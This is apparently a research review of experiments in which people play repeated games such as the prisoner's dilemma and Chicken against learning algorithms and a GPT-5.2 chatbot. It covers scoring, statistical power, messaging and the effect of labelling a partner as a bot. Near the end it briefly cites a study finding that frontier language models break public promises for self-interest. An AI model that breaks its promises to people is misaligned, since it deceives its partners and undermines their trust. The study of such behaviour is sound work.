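The simplest measure is the average payoff, a player's total earnings divided by the number of rounds. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used it throughout. Early rounds count as much as late ones, so if an algorithm needs 20 rounds to find out what its partner will accept, low earnings in those rounds fully count against its average.

Average payoffs are hard to combine across games. Players who choose at random average 0.54 in Chicken, 0.45 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.33 in Shapley's game. The same difference in payoff can also matter more in one game than in another. An extra 0.10 a round is more than half of what each player can gain over the maximin value by taking turns in Shapley's game, but only a fifth of what each can gain over it in Chicken if both yield.

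Crandall and colleagues therefore reported standardised payoffs, or z-scores, for their first study with people. Standardising a payoff means subtracting the game's average payoff and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the payoffs are spread. Suppose payoffs in Chicken average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and payoffs in Shapley's game average 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A player who earns 0.10 more than average scores 0.5 in Chicken and 2 in Shapley's game.

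A z-score only measures how well a player did relative to the others in the comparison. The scores average zero whether everybody cooperates or nobody does, and adding a weak player raises everyone else's scores. S++ could have a z-score well above zero and still miss most of the gain from cooperation.

The share of rounds with mutual cooperation, meaning rounds in which both players act out the Nash bargaining solution, runs from 0 to 100% however well the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, it should be compared with 25% rather than zero, because two players who toss coins will both choose the cooperative action that often on average. Mutual cooperation is harder to count where it means taking turns. If one player wins a single round of Shapley's game, that could be part of such an arrangement or just luck, so a researcher has to look at several rounds together.

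All of these can be calculated for self-play or separately for each type of partner. People, S++ and the model-based learner each serve as both player and partner, which gives nine scores to compare. Averaging over the three partner types gives a single "overall" score, but it weights them equally, as if a third of all partners were copies of S++.

### When payoff and cooperation disagree

Take three invented players, each with a different partner, in 50 rounds of the 2014 prisoner's dilemma:

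| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rounds in which both cooperate** | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| **Rounds in which only the partner defects** | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Rounds in which only the player defects** | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| **Rounds in which both defect** | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| **Player's average payoff** | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Partner's average payoff** | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| **Mutual cooperation** | 60% | 20% | 100% |

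Ben earns far more than Ada, although Ada's match has three times as much mutual cooperation. Ben and Cleo earn the same, but Ben's partner gets only the maximin value, while Cleo's gets three times that. That difference would certainly matter to their partners, though it might not matter to somebody hiring an agent to bargain for them.

In the most quoted 2014 result, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues concluded from the payoff S++ earned that it interacts with people as well as people interact with each other. But an algorithm can match the human average either by cooperating about as often as people do or by bullying some partners and fighting with others, and you can't tell which from its payoff alone.

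In practice the measures usually agree. Crandall and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between payoff and mutual cooperation, so the two share about 83% of their variation. But the exceptions are likely to involve players who try to take advantage of their partners, as S++ does at first.

### The 2014 results

In self-play, two copies of S++ earned more overall than two people did, and two people earned more than two copies of the model-based learner. The results of Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues differed by game:

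- In the prisoner's dilemma, S++ was clearly ahead of both people and the model-based learner over the whole 50 rounds.
- It was clearly ahead in Chaos too.
- In Shapley's game it did better than both, but by a less decisive margin.
- In Chicken it did not come out ahead, because the copies earned so little while they were trying to bully each other.

The S++ pairs earned more as the match went on in all four games. Neither pairs of people nor pairs of model-based learners improved consistently. The researchers remark that people often failed to find compromises that would have benefited both players.

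Because S++ was still improving, the Chicken result depends on where the scoring stops. Suppose two copies both stand firm for 30 rounds, earning nothing, and then yield together for good. After 50 rounds they have averaged 0.34, barely more than the 0.33 either could have earned by yielding from the start. After 200 rounds they would have averaged 0.71. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues stress the long-run improvement, which is real, but a person who has to play the algorithm for 50 rounds still goes through the low-scoring early rounds.

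The next table gives the results by partner, with people's payoffs as the standard:

| Partner | S++ compared with people | Model-based learner compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | About the same overall | Lower overall |
| **S++** | Higher in all four games | Lower overall |
| **Model-based learner** | Higher on average, but varying by game | Lower overall |

The researchers concluded that S++ matched or beat people against every type of partner. The table supports this, but the S++ score in the second row comes from matches between two copies of S++, so it only repeats the self-play result. A person who meets S++ has to work out what it is offering, while a copy of S++ already has the same list of deals and the same way of choosing among them. Most of the evidence that S++ is better than people comes from the bottom two rows. In the top row, where the partner is a person,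 S++ and people scored about the same.

The model-based learner's results are easier to interpret. It scored lower than people did with all three partners, as expected of a program that follows but never leads. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues took its low scores as evidence that people are better at these games than older learning algorithms. But they tested only one such algorithm, and probably not the strongest.

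They left the tit-for-tat-style program out of the charts, but mention that it was very effective in some situations, very poor in others, and scored lower overall than S++. Its score with people in each game would have been useful. Since the program did not learn, those scores would have given some idea of how much learning was worth in 50 rounds.

Scores in Chaos need separate care because the two roles have different payoffs. When both players choose *a*, which is the only equilibrium of the single-round game, the row player gets 0.46 and the column player gets 0.67. According to its caption, the 2014 chart shows the row player's payoff for every type of partner, including S++. This is presumably an error, since people always played column against S++. If the chart compares column scores with row scores, the role alone could produce a gap of 0.21 in Chaos between two equally good players.

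### The 2018 account

In an initial study by Crandall and colleagues, people played four repeated games of at least 50 rounds with other people, S++ and the model-based learner. Two copies of S++ learned to cooperate with each other, but S++ and a person reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people also failed to cooperate consistently.

In a 2017 preprint of the same paper, Crandall and colleagues made a stronger claim, that S++ cooperates with people "as frequently as people cooperate with each other". The more carefully worded published article still reported people's failure to cooperate but dropped the claim of equal frequency.

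This may not be a second experiment. It has the same number of games, types of partner and match length as the 2014 study, and five of the same authors. The article's main text does not specify whether its initial study is the 2014 one. Until this is settled, the two accounts, which may describe the same matches scored in two ways, should count as one piece of evidence.

If they are the same matches, the change of tone is striking. *On Man and Machines* (Ishowo-Oloko, 2017), a doctoral thesis by the 2014 study's lead author, reports that machines "now have the ability to outperform man in social interactions". It was completed in the spring of 2017, two months after the preprint, which had concluded that no existing algorithm established effective long-term relationships with both people and machines. Overlapping groups of researchers were describing very similar results, but one used the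 human score as the standard and the other used cooperation.

### As good as people, but still poor

Both descriptions can be accurate because people set a low standard in these games. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, two people playing each other both cooperate in 28% of rounds and both defect in the rest, and that the same happens when a person plays S++. Every player then averages about 0.31. S++ does as well as people do, but the players miss 72% of the gain available from mutual cooperation.

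A researcher can report this directly by dividing a player's gain over the maximin value by the gain that the Nash bargaining solution would have provided. In the example, that is 0.112/0.40, or 28%. Giving this share for both S++ and people would have prevented much of the confusion by showing that they did equally badly.

If the participants had practised first and then cooperated with each other in 60% of rounds, the same S++ might have looked much worse than people. Or it might have improved too, since practised people could be better partners for S++ as well. A result of "about the same" among inexperienced players doesn't show which would have happened.

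Low scores all round also make it hard to rank the players. If people misunderstand the payoff table, or give up on their partners after a few bad rounds, even an excellent algorithm may get little cooperation from them and score about as low as a weak one.

S++ did cooperate well with its own copy, which allows a rough check on whether its human partners alone explain its trouble cooperating with people. In a simple model, a match succeeds only if each player independently does its part. If people do so half the time and S++ does so 90% of the time, two people will succeed in 25% of matches, S++ and a person in 45%, and two copies of S++ in 81%. A skilled player should therefore do noticeably better with people than people do with each other, even though the weaker player holds it back.

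The published results don't show that pattern. S++ did much better than people in self-play, but about as well as them when the partner was a person. This simple model is surely wrong in its details, and the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate advantage. Still, the most likely explanation is that S++ succeeds in self-play partly because its partner makes decisions in the same way.

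### How many matches support the verdict

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues write that the participants played all four games, "each of which against four different (unknown) associates". This probably means that each person played four matches, one of each game, with a different kind of partner each time. It could also mean that everyone played every game with all four kinds of partner, but those 16 matches would take at least 800 rounds, or more than two hours at ten seconds a round.

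On that reading, dividing 58 people among four kinds of partner gives 14 or 15 people for each combination of game and partner. In each game, those who played another person formed only about seven pairs, so the human standard comes from about seven matches per game.

The smallest difference such a study could find depends on how much payoffs vary from match to match. For the prisoner's dilemma, a standard deviation of 0.2 is a reasonable assumption, because that is what would result if half the matches settled into mutual cooperation at 0.60 and the other half into mutual defection at 0.20.

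Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The power of a study is its probability of getting a significant result when a real difference of a given size exists, and 80% is a common target. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and 14 or 15 matches on each side, the true difference must be at least about 0.21 a round for the study to have 80% power. With only seven matches on the human side, it must be at least about 0.27.

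Those are very large differences. In the prisoner's dilemma, 0.27 is about two-thirds of the gap between constant defection and constant cooperation. In Shapley's game the entire gap between random play and perfect turn-taking is 0.17. If payoffs there varied as much as in the prisoner's dilemma, a study of this size would usually fail to distinguish an algorithm that takes turns perfectly from one that plays at random. (They probably vary less in Shapley's game, which would help.)

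If S++ really earned 0.10 less per round with people than people earn with each other, a study with 14 or 15 matches in one group and seven in the other would find a significant difference less than one time in five. A difference of 0.10 is a quarter of the gain from cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma.

Combining the four games raises the totals to 58 matches between S++ and a person and 29 between two people, enough for an 80% chance of finding a difference of about 0.13. But an overall average can hide differences that cancel out, such as an advantage in Chaos and a disadvantage in Chicken. If each person did play 16 matches, each game alone would have that many matches.

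Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues drew error bars of one standard error on their charts but reported no significance tests. Checking whether two of these bars overlap is not enough to prove that the results differ or that they are equal. When two equally long bars just touch, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 16% of the time.

The self-play result in favour of S++ is better supported. Researchers can run two copies of a program as often as they like, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human pairs. The gap between S++ pairs and human pairs was also clear in two of the four games. In the last of Crandall and colleagues' studies, which had 66 volunteers, pairs of S++ again cooperated more than pairs of people when the players could not talk.

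### Why finding no difference is not finding equality

A study may find no significant difference because the two players are equally good or because the study was too small. A confidence interval shows which explanation is more plausible by giving the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. If S++ and people had exactly the same average in one of the 2014 games, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.19 to +0.19, given the assumed standard deviation, so S++ could still be much better or much worse than people at that game.

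To show that two players are about equally good, researchers need an equivalence test, which, unlike a standard test, assumes a meaningful difference until the data rule it out. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. They then run two tests. One must rule out that the algorithm is worse than people by more than the margin, and the other that it is better by more than the margin. At the usual 5% level, both tests succeed if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin in both directions.

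Even if the averages were identical, the data from a single 2014 game could establish equality only to within about 0.16 a round, while all four games combined could establish it to within about 0.08. The combined margin is respectable, and a formal test on the combined data might have supported a modest version of the 2014 claim, though it would not have supported the same claim about any particular game.

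A margin of 0.05 would be more convincing, but it would take far more people. If the two true averages were identical, the study would need about 275 matches of each kind to have an 80% chance of passing the test. For a single game, that means about 275 people playing S++ and another 550 playing each other. A margin of 0.10 would need about 70 matches of each kind.

The margin should also depend on the game. A difference of 0.05 is an eighth of the gain from cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma but nearly a third of it in Shapley's game. Setting the margin at a fixed share of that gain, perhaps 10% or 15%, would be more consistent across games. In Shapley's game, however, even 15% is only 0.025 a round, so the required sample could be impractically large.

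Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues sometimes make the one-sided claim that new algorithms are learning to cooperate "at least as well as humans". This requires a non-inferiority test, which only has to rule out that the algorithm is worse than people by more than a set margin. With a margin of 0.05, the test would need about 200 matches on each side. That is fewer than an equivalence test would need, because it does not matter how much better the algorithm might be.

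### Why 50 rounds are not 50 observations

It would be a serious mistake to treat every round as a separate observation. Fourteen or fifteen matches of 50 rounds contain about 725 rounds, so counting rounds instead of matches would make the standard errors about seven times smaller.

Rounds in the same match depend on one another because players respond to what has already happened. If two players both use the harsh trigger strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, we can predict the next forty rounds from the first ten rounds of cooperation, so those forty rounds add almost no information about how other pairs would play. If every match settled immediately into steady cooperation or steady defection, 725 rounds would give only as much information about the average as 14 or 15 independent observations, one for each match.

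The standard correction divides the number of rounds by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of rounds per match and ρ measures how alike rounds from the same match are. If ρ is zero, every round counts in full. If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 25.5, so 725 rounds are worth about 28 independent ones. Even if rounds in the same match are only slightly alike, with a ρ of 0.1, 725 rounds are worth about 123.

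Ignoring this can make chance variation look like a real difference. Suppose S++ averages 0.05 more per round than people in a game with 14 or 15 matches on one side and seven on the other. If each match is treated as one observation, the difference is about half a standard error, which could easily be chance. Treating each round as a separate observation raises it to nearly four standard errors, which would normally pass as overwhelming evidence.

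The two members of a human pair are not independent either. Both always have the same mutual cooperation score, so counting it twice adds nothing. Their payoffs are also related, in a way that depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players tend to earn the same once play has settled down. In Chicken, a successful bully earns 1.00 while the partner earns 0.33, so a high payoff for one player goes with a low payoff for the other. The pair is therefore the natural unit, and seven pairs give seven observations.

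Each participant also appears in several matches, and an unusually trusting person may be trusting in all four games. People in the same session may also behave similarly, especially if they played one another in different games. A sound analysis would reduce each match to one score per measure, then use a statistical model that gives each person their own baseline and allows for differences between sessions. With groups of about six, the 58 participants made up only about ten sessions.

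## Letting the players send messages

In the 2014 matches, players could propose a deal only by acting on it. A person who wanted mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma had to cooperate first, give up 0.20 a round while the partner defected, and hope that the partner understood. By sending a message, a player can make the same proposal without giving up anything. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk because they are not binding and do not change the payoffs.

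In a prisoner's dilemma played once, cheap talk should make no difference, because defecting still gives each player a higher score. In a repeated game, a believable message can give a player enough confidence in the partner to make cooperation worthwhile.

Crandall and colleagues therefore gave S++ the ability to send and use messages, and named the new version S# (pronounced "S sharp"). Without messages, the two programs are identical. Most learning algorithms contain little that could be turned into messages a person would understand. The model-based learner, for example, has only a table of counts and estimated values. But S++ always follows some expert, and most experts use a strategy that can be stated in a sentence, such as "let's both cooperate, and I'll punish you if you don't".

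### How S# chooses its messages

Each expert has its own state machine, a set of numbered states with rules that specify which events move the program from one state to another and which message it sends when that happens. For a trigger strategy that offers a fair deal, the sequence runs as follows:

1. When S# starts to follow the expert, it proposes the deal and threatens to punish any departure.
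2. While the partner keeps the deal, it sends praise.
3. If the partner departs from the deal, it complains, and if the partner gained by departing, it announces a punishment.
4. During the punishment, it gloats about the partner's lower payoffs.
5. Once the punishment is complete, it says that it forgives the partner and proposes the deal again.

S# chooses its phrases from a fixed list. General events trigger them, such as an unsatisfactory payoff or a partner who profits from breaking a deal, so the same state machines work in any game. Only the proposals have to mention the specific game. S# names the actions in a normal-form game, but in games with many moves per round it uses phrases such as "I get the higher payoff" and leaves the partner to work out the details.

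At the start of each round, each player sends a message without seeing the other's. S# usually does what it proposes, because its proposals describe the strategy it is following. But it can switch to another expert after poor results, so it may not carry out its threats and promises.

S# also speaks less to partners who ignore its proposals. An honest statement of its plans could help such a partner exploit it, and people also use silence to show displeasure. In *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games* (Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018), the program speaks with probability 1 − 0.1*b* after the partner has ignored *b* proposals, for *b* up to nine. After five ignored proposals, for example, it speaks half the time.

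### How S# uses its partner's proposals

S++ considers every expert whose potential is at least its aspiration level α. S# considers only those whose plans also match the partner's latest proposal. If no expert meets both conditions, S# ignores the proposal and chooses as S++ would.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 0, 1, 3 and 5, if the aspiration level α has fallen to 2.4, S++ could offer deals worth 4, 3 or 2.5 to itself. If the partner then proposes mutual cooperation, S# considers only the experts for the deal worth 3 and doesn't try the others. If α is still 3.2, the proposal has no effect. A person's proposals therefore cannot stop S# from opening greedily, but they can shorten its search once α is low enough.

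A player that uses its partner's proposals can be cheated. The partner could propose mutual cooperation in every round and then defect each time. S# limits the damage by considering proposals less often the more its partner fails to follow them.

Oudah and colleagues built a second talking program, EEE#, by adding messages to the older expert algorithm EEE. EEE# handles broken promises by a different rule. It values a proposed deal at a weighted average of the payoff the deal promises and the average payoff the matching expert has earned so far. The weight on the promised payoff is 1/(1 + κ/9), where κ is the number of rounds for which the program has followed that expert, so proposals count most at the beginning, before the program has any experience with the expert. If a partner promises a deal worth 3 but the expert has averaged only 1 over nine rounds, the weight is one half and the program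 values the deal at 2.

### People and S# in three games

Crandall and colleagues' three studies with people included 220 participants and 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 volunteers played Chicken, the Alternator Game and the prisoner's dilemma with one another and with S#, on a screen that hid their partner's identity. Some could send messages, but according to the preprint, they had to choose from the same 19 phrases as S#.

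The Alternator Game rewards taking turns. With the payoffs Oudah and colleagues used, the best outcome for the pair gives one player 100 and the other 40, so players who alternate get an average of 70 each. If both go for the 100 in the same round, both get nothing.

Without messages, people seldom established cooperation, either with each other or with S#. Messages doubled the share of rounds with mutual cooperation in both cases. Pairs of S# cooperated most often. Even without messages, they cooperated about as often as pairs that included people did with messages.

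The doubling suggests that much of S++'s earlier trouble with people arose because they didn't understand what it was offering. It also raises the human benchmark, so matching people who can talk is a greater achievement than matching people who mostly fail to cooperate. But the match is only approximate. One of Crandall and colleagues' analyses used 36 pairings of each kind that involved people, or about 12 per game if they were divided evenly. That is too few to rule out a moderate difference between S# and a human partner.

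Messages helped partly because both people and S# reached two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation sooner. After that, people were less likely than S# to keep cooperating, and a sizeable share of them also broke some of their promises.

The researchers estimated how often human pairs would have cooperated if everyone had been loyal and kept their word but otherwise behaved the same. The human pairs would have done nearly as well as pairs of S#. The estimate shows that people lost the gains from cooperation through disloyalty and broken promises. It is less reliable as a forecast of how loyal, honest people would play, because other behaviour would probably change too. Someone whose partner never breaks a deal might trust that partner sooner, or might try to exploit them.

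Broken promises are normal in this kind of experiment. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and Fudenberg studied repeated games in which players' intended actions sometimes failed. Most messages players sent about their intentions were honest, but most participants lied at least occasionally.

After the games with messages, participants in the 2018 study rated their partner's intelligence, the clarity of its intentions and the usefulness of the communication on five-point scales. Their ratings of S# and of people did not differ significantly. This is a little surprising, because S# sent more threats and hateful messages and less praise than people did.

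Participants also judged S# to be human about as often as they judged real people to be. This is a much weaker result than passing as human in open conversation, because the fixed list of messages kept people from joking, asking questions or explaining themselves, which removed most of the clues that would have given S# away.

### Plans matter more than praise or blame

The earlier paper *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner* (Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues, 2015) compared the effects of different messages, using a version of S++ for games with several moves per round. Some people played with the algorithm without messages. For others, a small humanoid robot spoke the algorithm's messages aloud. These messages either commented only on past moves ("feedback") or also announced and proposed plans. The robot ignored what people said back.

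The players faced a prisoner's dilemma in the form of a maze, and then the Block Game. In the Block Game, two players take turns choosing from nine numbered blocks until each has three. A set scores the sum of its numbers if the blocks all share a colour, all share a shape, or all differ in both. Any other set loses points. One player can collect the squares for 40 points while the other gets the triangles for 10, so if they alternate who gets the squares, each averages 25. A safer pattern is for each player to take three blocks that all differ in colour and shape, which gives both 18.

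The table shows how many of the 12 matches in each group had reached the best cooperative outcome after about 50 rounds. The half points seem to come from matches that fell between two outcomes.

| Players | Maze: both cooperate | Block Game: take turns with the squares |
|---|---|---|
| **Two people, silent** | 3 | 2 |
| **Two people, talking freely** | 12 | 7 |
| **Person and S++, silent** | 5 | 1.5 |
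| **Person and S++, feedback only** | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| **Person and S++, feedback and plans** | 9.5 | 9 |

Feedback alone made little difference in the maze and only a modest one in the Block Game. Adding plans made a large difference in both. People who heard the robot knew their partner was a machine, which complicates the comparison with the silent matches but not the one between feedback alone and feedback with plans, because the robot was present in both.

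The human pairs could say anything they liked, which made them a harder benchmark than pairs limited to 19 phrases. All 12 pairs cooperated in the maze. The program did worse than they did there, but slightly better than people in the Block Game.

In their 2018 paper, Oudah and colleagues varied the tone of the messages. Ninety-six people each played four games of 50 rounds, half of them with S# and half with EEE#. In each game the program had a different persona:

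- **Carnegie** followed the advice in Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. After punishing a partner, it might say "I'm really sorry I had to do that."
- **Biff** insulted its partner. Its equivalent message was "in your face."
- **Spock** stated facts without emotion: "I punished u."
- **Thumper** used its partner's proposals but sent no messages of its own.

The silent persona earned less and got less cooperation than any of the three talking ones, including the insulting one. Carnegie and Spock performed about equally well on every measure, including how much people liked them. Avoiding insults seems to have helped the programs' reputations, but there was no sign that warmth helped further.

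In a second experiment, with 48 people, the researchers removed S#'s ability to state plans and understand proposals. Without this ability, the friendly persona did not do significantly better than silence, while the full version of S# beat all the reduced versions in both earnings and reputation. Together with the robot study, this is good evidence that talk helps mainly by telling the partner what the program will do and what the partner should do in return. Neither persona experiment included human pairs, so they cannot show whether any of these programs did as well as a person would have.

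### Free conversation with GPT-5.2

S# can use only a fixed set of phrases, whereas the participants in *Playing Against the Machine* could write whatever they liked to a chatbot running on GPT-5.2. Three groups played the chatbot: one without chat, one with a single conversation before each supergame, and one with a conversation before every round. A fourth group played other people, with a conversation before every round. Everyone played seven supergames of the prisoner's dilemma with a continuation probability δ of 0.8.

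| | AI, no chat | AI, one chat before play | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 54 | 72 | 54 | 54 |
| **Rounds in which the participant cooperated** | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| **Rounds in which both players cooperated** | 45% | 81% | 83% | 69% |

A single conversation raised people's cooperation by 35 percentage points, and talking before every round added almost nothing more. The payoffs help explain why one conversation was enough. Players earned 37 points for defecting against a cooperator, 30 each for mutual cooperation, 17 each for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating with a defector. Compared with always defecting, the harsh trigger strategy gains 45 points on average if the partner uses it too, and loses 17 if the partner always defects. It is therefore worth using if a player sees at least a 27% chance that the partner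 will use it. A short conversation could easily persuade a doubtful player that the chance is that high.

There was little lost cooperation for further conversation to restore, because GPT-5.2 cooperated at the start of about nine out of ten supergames or more in every group. When cooperation broke down, the person had nearly always defected first. In Dvorak and Fehrler's earlier study of human pairs, which used the same payoffs and δ, chatting every round raised cooperation by 11 points more than chatting once. The difference between the studies could be due to GPT-5.2's reliability or to the false signals in the earlier study, which gave people more misunderstandings to clear up.

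Mutual cooperation was 14 points higher with the AI than with a human partner. People's own cooperation was only 8 points higher, which was not quite statistically significant, and that gap shrank to 3 points over the last three supergames. The difference in mutual cooperation was larger partly because the AI cooperated more consistently than a human partner, so more of the participant's cooperative choices met with cooperation. That would matter to anybody choosing a partner, but it does not show that people are more willing to cooperate with an AI.

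The 8-point difference is also harder to interpret than the 35-point rise. The change of laboratory between groups could account for the smaller figure but is unlikely to explain the larger one, and the longer chat windows with the AI may have led to clearer agreements. The experiment included no human pairs playing without chat, so the 35-point rise cannot be compared with a similar change among human pairs.

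### Estimated strategies

The researchers also estimated which strategies people used, by finding the mix of six candidates that best fitted their choices. These are the estimated shares:

| Strategy | AI, no chat | AI, one chat before play | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| **Always cooperate** | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
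| **Tit-for-tat** | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| **Harsh trigger strategy** | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| **Two others** | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

Unconditional defection almost disappeared once people could chat. With chat every round, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat against a person and unconditional cooperation against the AI. This is only weak evidence that people trust the AI more. Always cooperating, tit-for-tat and the harsh trigger strategy all produce the same choices until somebody defects, and only 16% of rounds in the AI group with chat every round came after a defection. The difference in unconditional cooperation, 40% against the AI and 15% against a person, also falls just short of statistical significance.

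*Playing Against the Machine* also reports that participants kept their promises to cooperate more often than they carried out their threats to punish. In the group that chatted with the AI every round, players who stated a rule of conditional cooperation followed it in 98% of the cases the researchers could check. Players who threatened punishment carried it out in 50% of 108 cases.

These figures combine messages from people and from GPT-5.2, and most of them must describe GPT-5.2. The researchers coded 849 sets of messages from people in this group. Only 1.6% of these, or about 14, contained a threat, so at least 94 of the 108 threats came from the chatbot. By the same reasoning, nearly all the statements of conditional cooperation did too. The asymmetry may be real, but it mainly shows how closely this chatbot's actions match its words.

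Another language model might be less reliable. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier language models "easily break public promises for self-interest". If people came to expect this, they would trust agreements with a chatbot less, and a single conversation might no longer be enough. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tests messages between pairs of language models in ten-round repeated games. Like other self-play experiments, it does not show how people would respond to the same messages.

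### Learning or coordination by language

The 2014 study tested whether an algorithm could learn to deal with a stranger from the stranger's actions alone. Once the players can talk, an algorithm can succeed with much less learning. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, people cooperated in the first round of a supergame 58% of the time without chat and 92% of the time after one conversation. Neither player had seen the other act in that supergame, so the difference cannot come from the AI adapting to the person's play.

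Without chat, people seem to have discovered more slowly that the AI was a good partner. Mutual cooperation in that group rose from 34% in the first three supergames to 52% in the last three. In the group that had one conversation before play, it started at 79% and ended at 83%. People learned from the conversation much of what they would otherwise have had to learn from experience, and they learned more from it than the other group did from seven silent games.

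The choice of learning algorithm still matters when the players can talk. S# and EEE# had the same experts and the same messages but different rules for choosing an expert, and S# earned more with each of the three talking personas. After its partner exploited it, S# defected in the next round 76% of the time, compared with 27% for EEE#, so people found S# much harder to exploit. The two programs also process proposals differently, which may account for some of the gap.

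A cleaner test would give the same messages to a program that learns and to one that never changes its strategy. The fixed program could announce that it will cooperate as long as its partner does, and then play tit-for-tat. In the prisoner's dilemma it might do as well as S# or GPT-5.2, whose play the researchers found closest to tit-for-tat in all three AI groups. Chicken would be more revealing, because a partner could promise to yield and then stand firm in every round. A program that kept trusting the promise, or kept punishing the partner for breaking it, would do badly for the rest of the match.

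## Telling people that their partner is a machine

In the 2014 and 2018 matches, the researchers hid the partner's identity, so the results describe how people treat a partner who might be human. Outside the laboratory, people often know they are dealing with a machine, and this can change how they respond to the same moves. They may expect less cooperation from it, feel less guilty about exploiting it, or not care how much it earns. Researchers call the resulting drop in cooperation the machine penalty. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), an overview, describes it as a recurrent finding, although AI's overall effect on cooperation is inconsistent.

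### Separating the partner from the label

In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used a 2×2 design to separate the effect of how a machine plays from the effect of telling people that their partner is a machine. Each of the 698 participants played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either S++ or another person, without exchanging messages. Within each group, the researchers told some participants that their partner was human and others that it was a bot.

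People cooperated in 46% of rounds with S++ and 41% with a human partner, averaged over the two labels. Calling the partner a bot lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points. If the label cost 10 points with either kind of partner, these averages imply roughly the following rates:

| | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner was S++** | 51% (160 people) | 41% (188 people) |
| **Partner was a person** | 46% (170 people) | 36% (180 people) |

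If all participants had been told the truth about their partner, the experiment would have included only the 41% and 46% groups, and S++ would have looked like a slightly worse partner than a human. S++ would have looked better than a human in an experiment that always presented it as one, because the comparison would have been 51% with 46%. Someone who plans to use S++ openly needs the first comparison, but it doesn't show that S++ plays worse than people do.

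The advantage of S++ grew over the match. Cooperation with human partners declined from round to round, while cooperation with S++ stayed fairly steady. By the end, players cooperated about as much with S++ labelled as a bot as with people labelled as human, mainly because cooperation between people had fallen.

### Why the gap lasted

Telling people that their partner was a bot made no clear difference to cooperation in round 1 but significantly reduced it in rounds 2 and 3, whatever the partner had done before. Perhaps people treated both kinds of partner alike at first and then judged a bot's moves more harshly. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the margin of error in round 1 is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in round 3.

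The gap then persisted through all 50 rounds, so experience with S++ did not remove it. The researchers told another 190 people, before they played S++, that the data suggested they would do better by treating the bot like a human, but these people behaved essentially the same as those who knew they were playing a bot and got no advice. This was a weak treatment, since a player who reads one sentence about what usually works still doesn't know what this bot will do if they cooperate.

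S++ had no information about the label, but people's defections lowered its aspiration level, the average payoff it treats as good enough. That level started at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and fell further when people knew they were playing a bot. A lower aspiration level lets S++ consider more of its experts, which makes it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. For example, with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5 and Crandall's learning rate, S++ would end round 50 with an aspiration level of about 2.6 if it had averaged 2 a round, and about 2.4 if it had averaged 1.5. The second level is low enough for S++ to offer to take turns exploiting each other, which gives each player an average of 2.5.

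Some of the 10-point gap may therefore come from S++ becoming less cooperative after people defected, which gave them more reason to defect. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) avoided much of this feedback by using simple scripted partners. In its first experiment, 2,053 people played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, without conversation, with a program that they believed was either a bot or a person. The program always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit-for-tat.

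People cooperated less with the program when they thought it was a bot. When the program always cooperated, this difference grew over the ten rounds, even though the program made the same moves whatever people believed about it. When the program always defected, the difference had reversed by round 7, and people cooperated more if they thought it was a bot, perhaps because they were still trying to get it to cooperate.

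The label also affected the next match. People who had just played a supposed bot cooperated less with a new human partner, even after the researchers controlled for how they had played before. An experiment in which each person knowingly plays both machines and people could therefore underestimate how well people normally cooperate with each other.

### An algorithm that copies people

Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, found a way to keep the partner's play roughly constant without lying about its identity. Their 1,847 online participants played ten supergames of the prisoner's dilemma, without messages. Each participant faced one of three types of opponent, and the researchers truthfully told them which:

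- **Another person.**
- **An imitator**, an algorithm that copied human play. For each supergame it picked one person from the human matches at random. In each round, it looked up what that person had done after the same sequence of moves. If they had cooperated on three of four such occasions, it cooperated with probability 75%. If they had never faced that sequence, it used their choices after the same previous round, or other people's choices if necessary.
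- **A payoff maximiser**, a reinforcement learner trained in advance to earn as much as possible against the imitator.

The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round of a supergame, leaving out the first three supergames as practice.

| Continuation probability δ | With a person | With the imitator | With the payoff maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.40** | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| **0.55** | 53% | 30% | 8% |
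| **0.85** | 77% | 65% | 57% |

People cooperated significantly less with the imitator than with other people at all three values of δ, even though they knew that it copied human behaviour. Over all rounds, the gap at δ = 0.85 was 10 points, about the same as the drop in cooperation caused by the label in the 2019 experiment. However, the imitator is only an approximate copy. It seems to sample from a person's choices across all their supergames, so it would not reproduce how people's play changed with experience.

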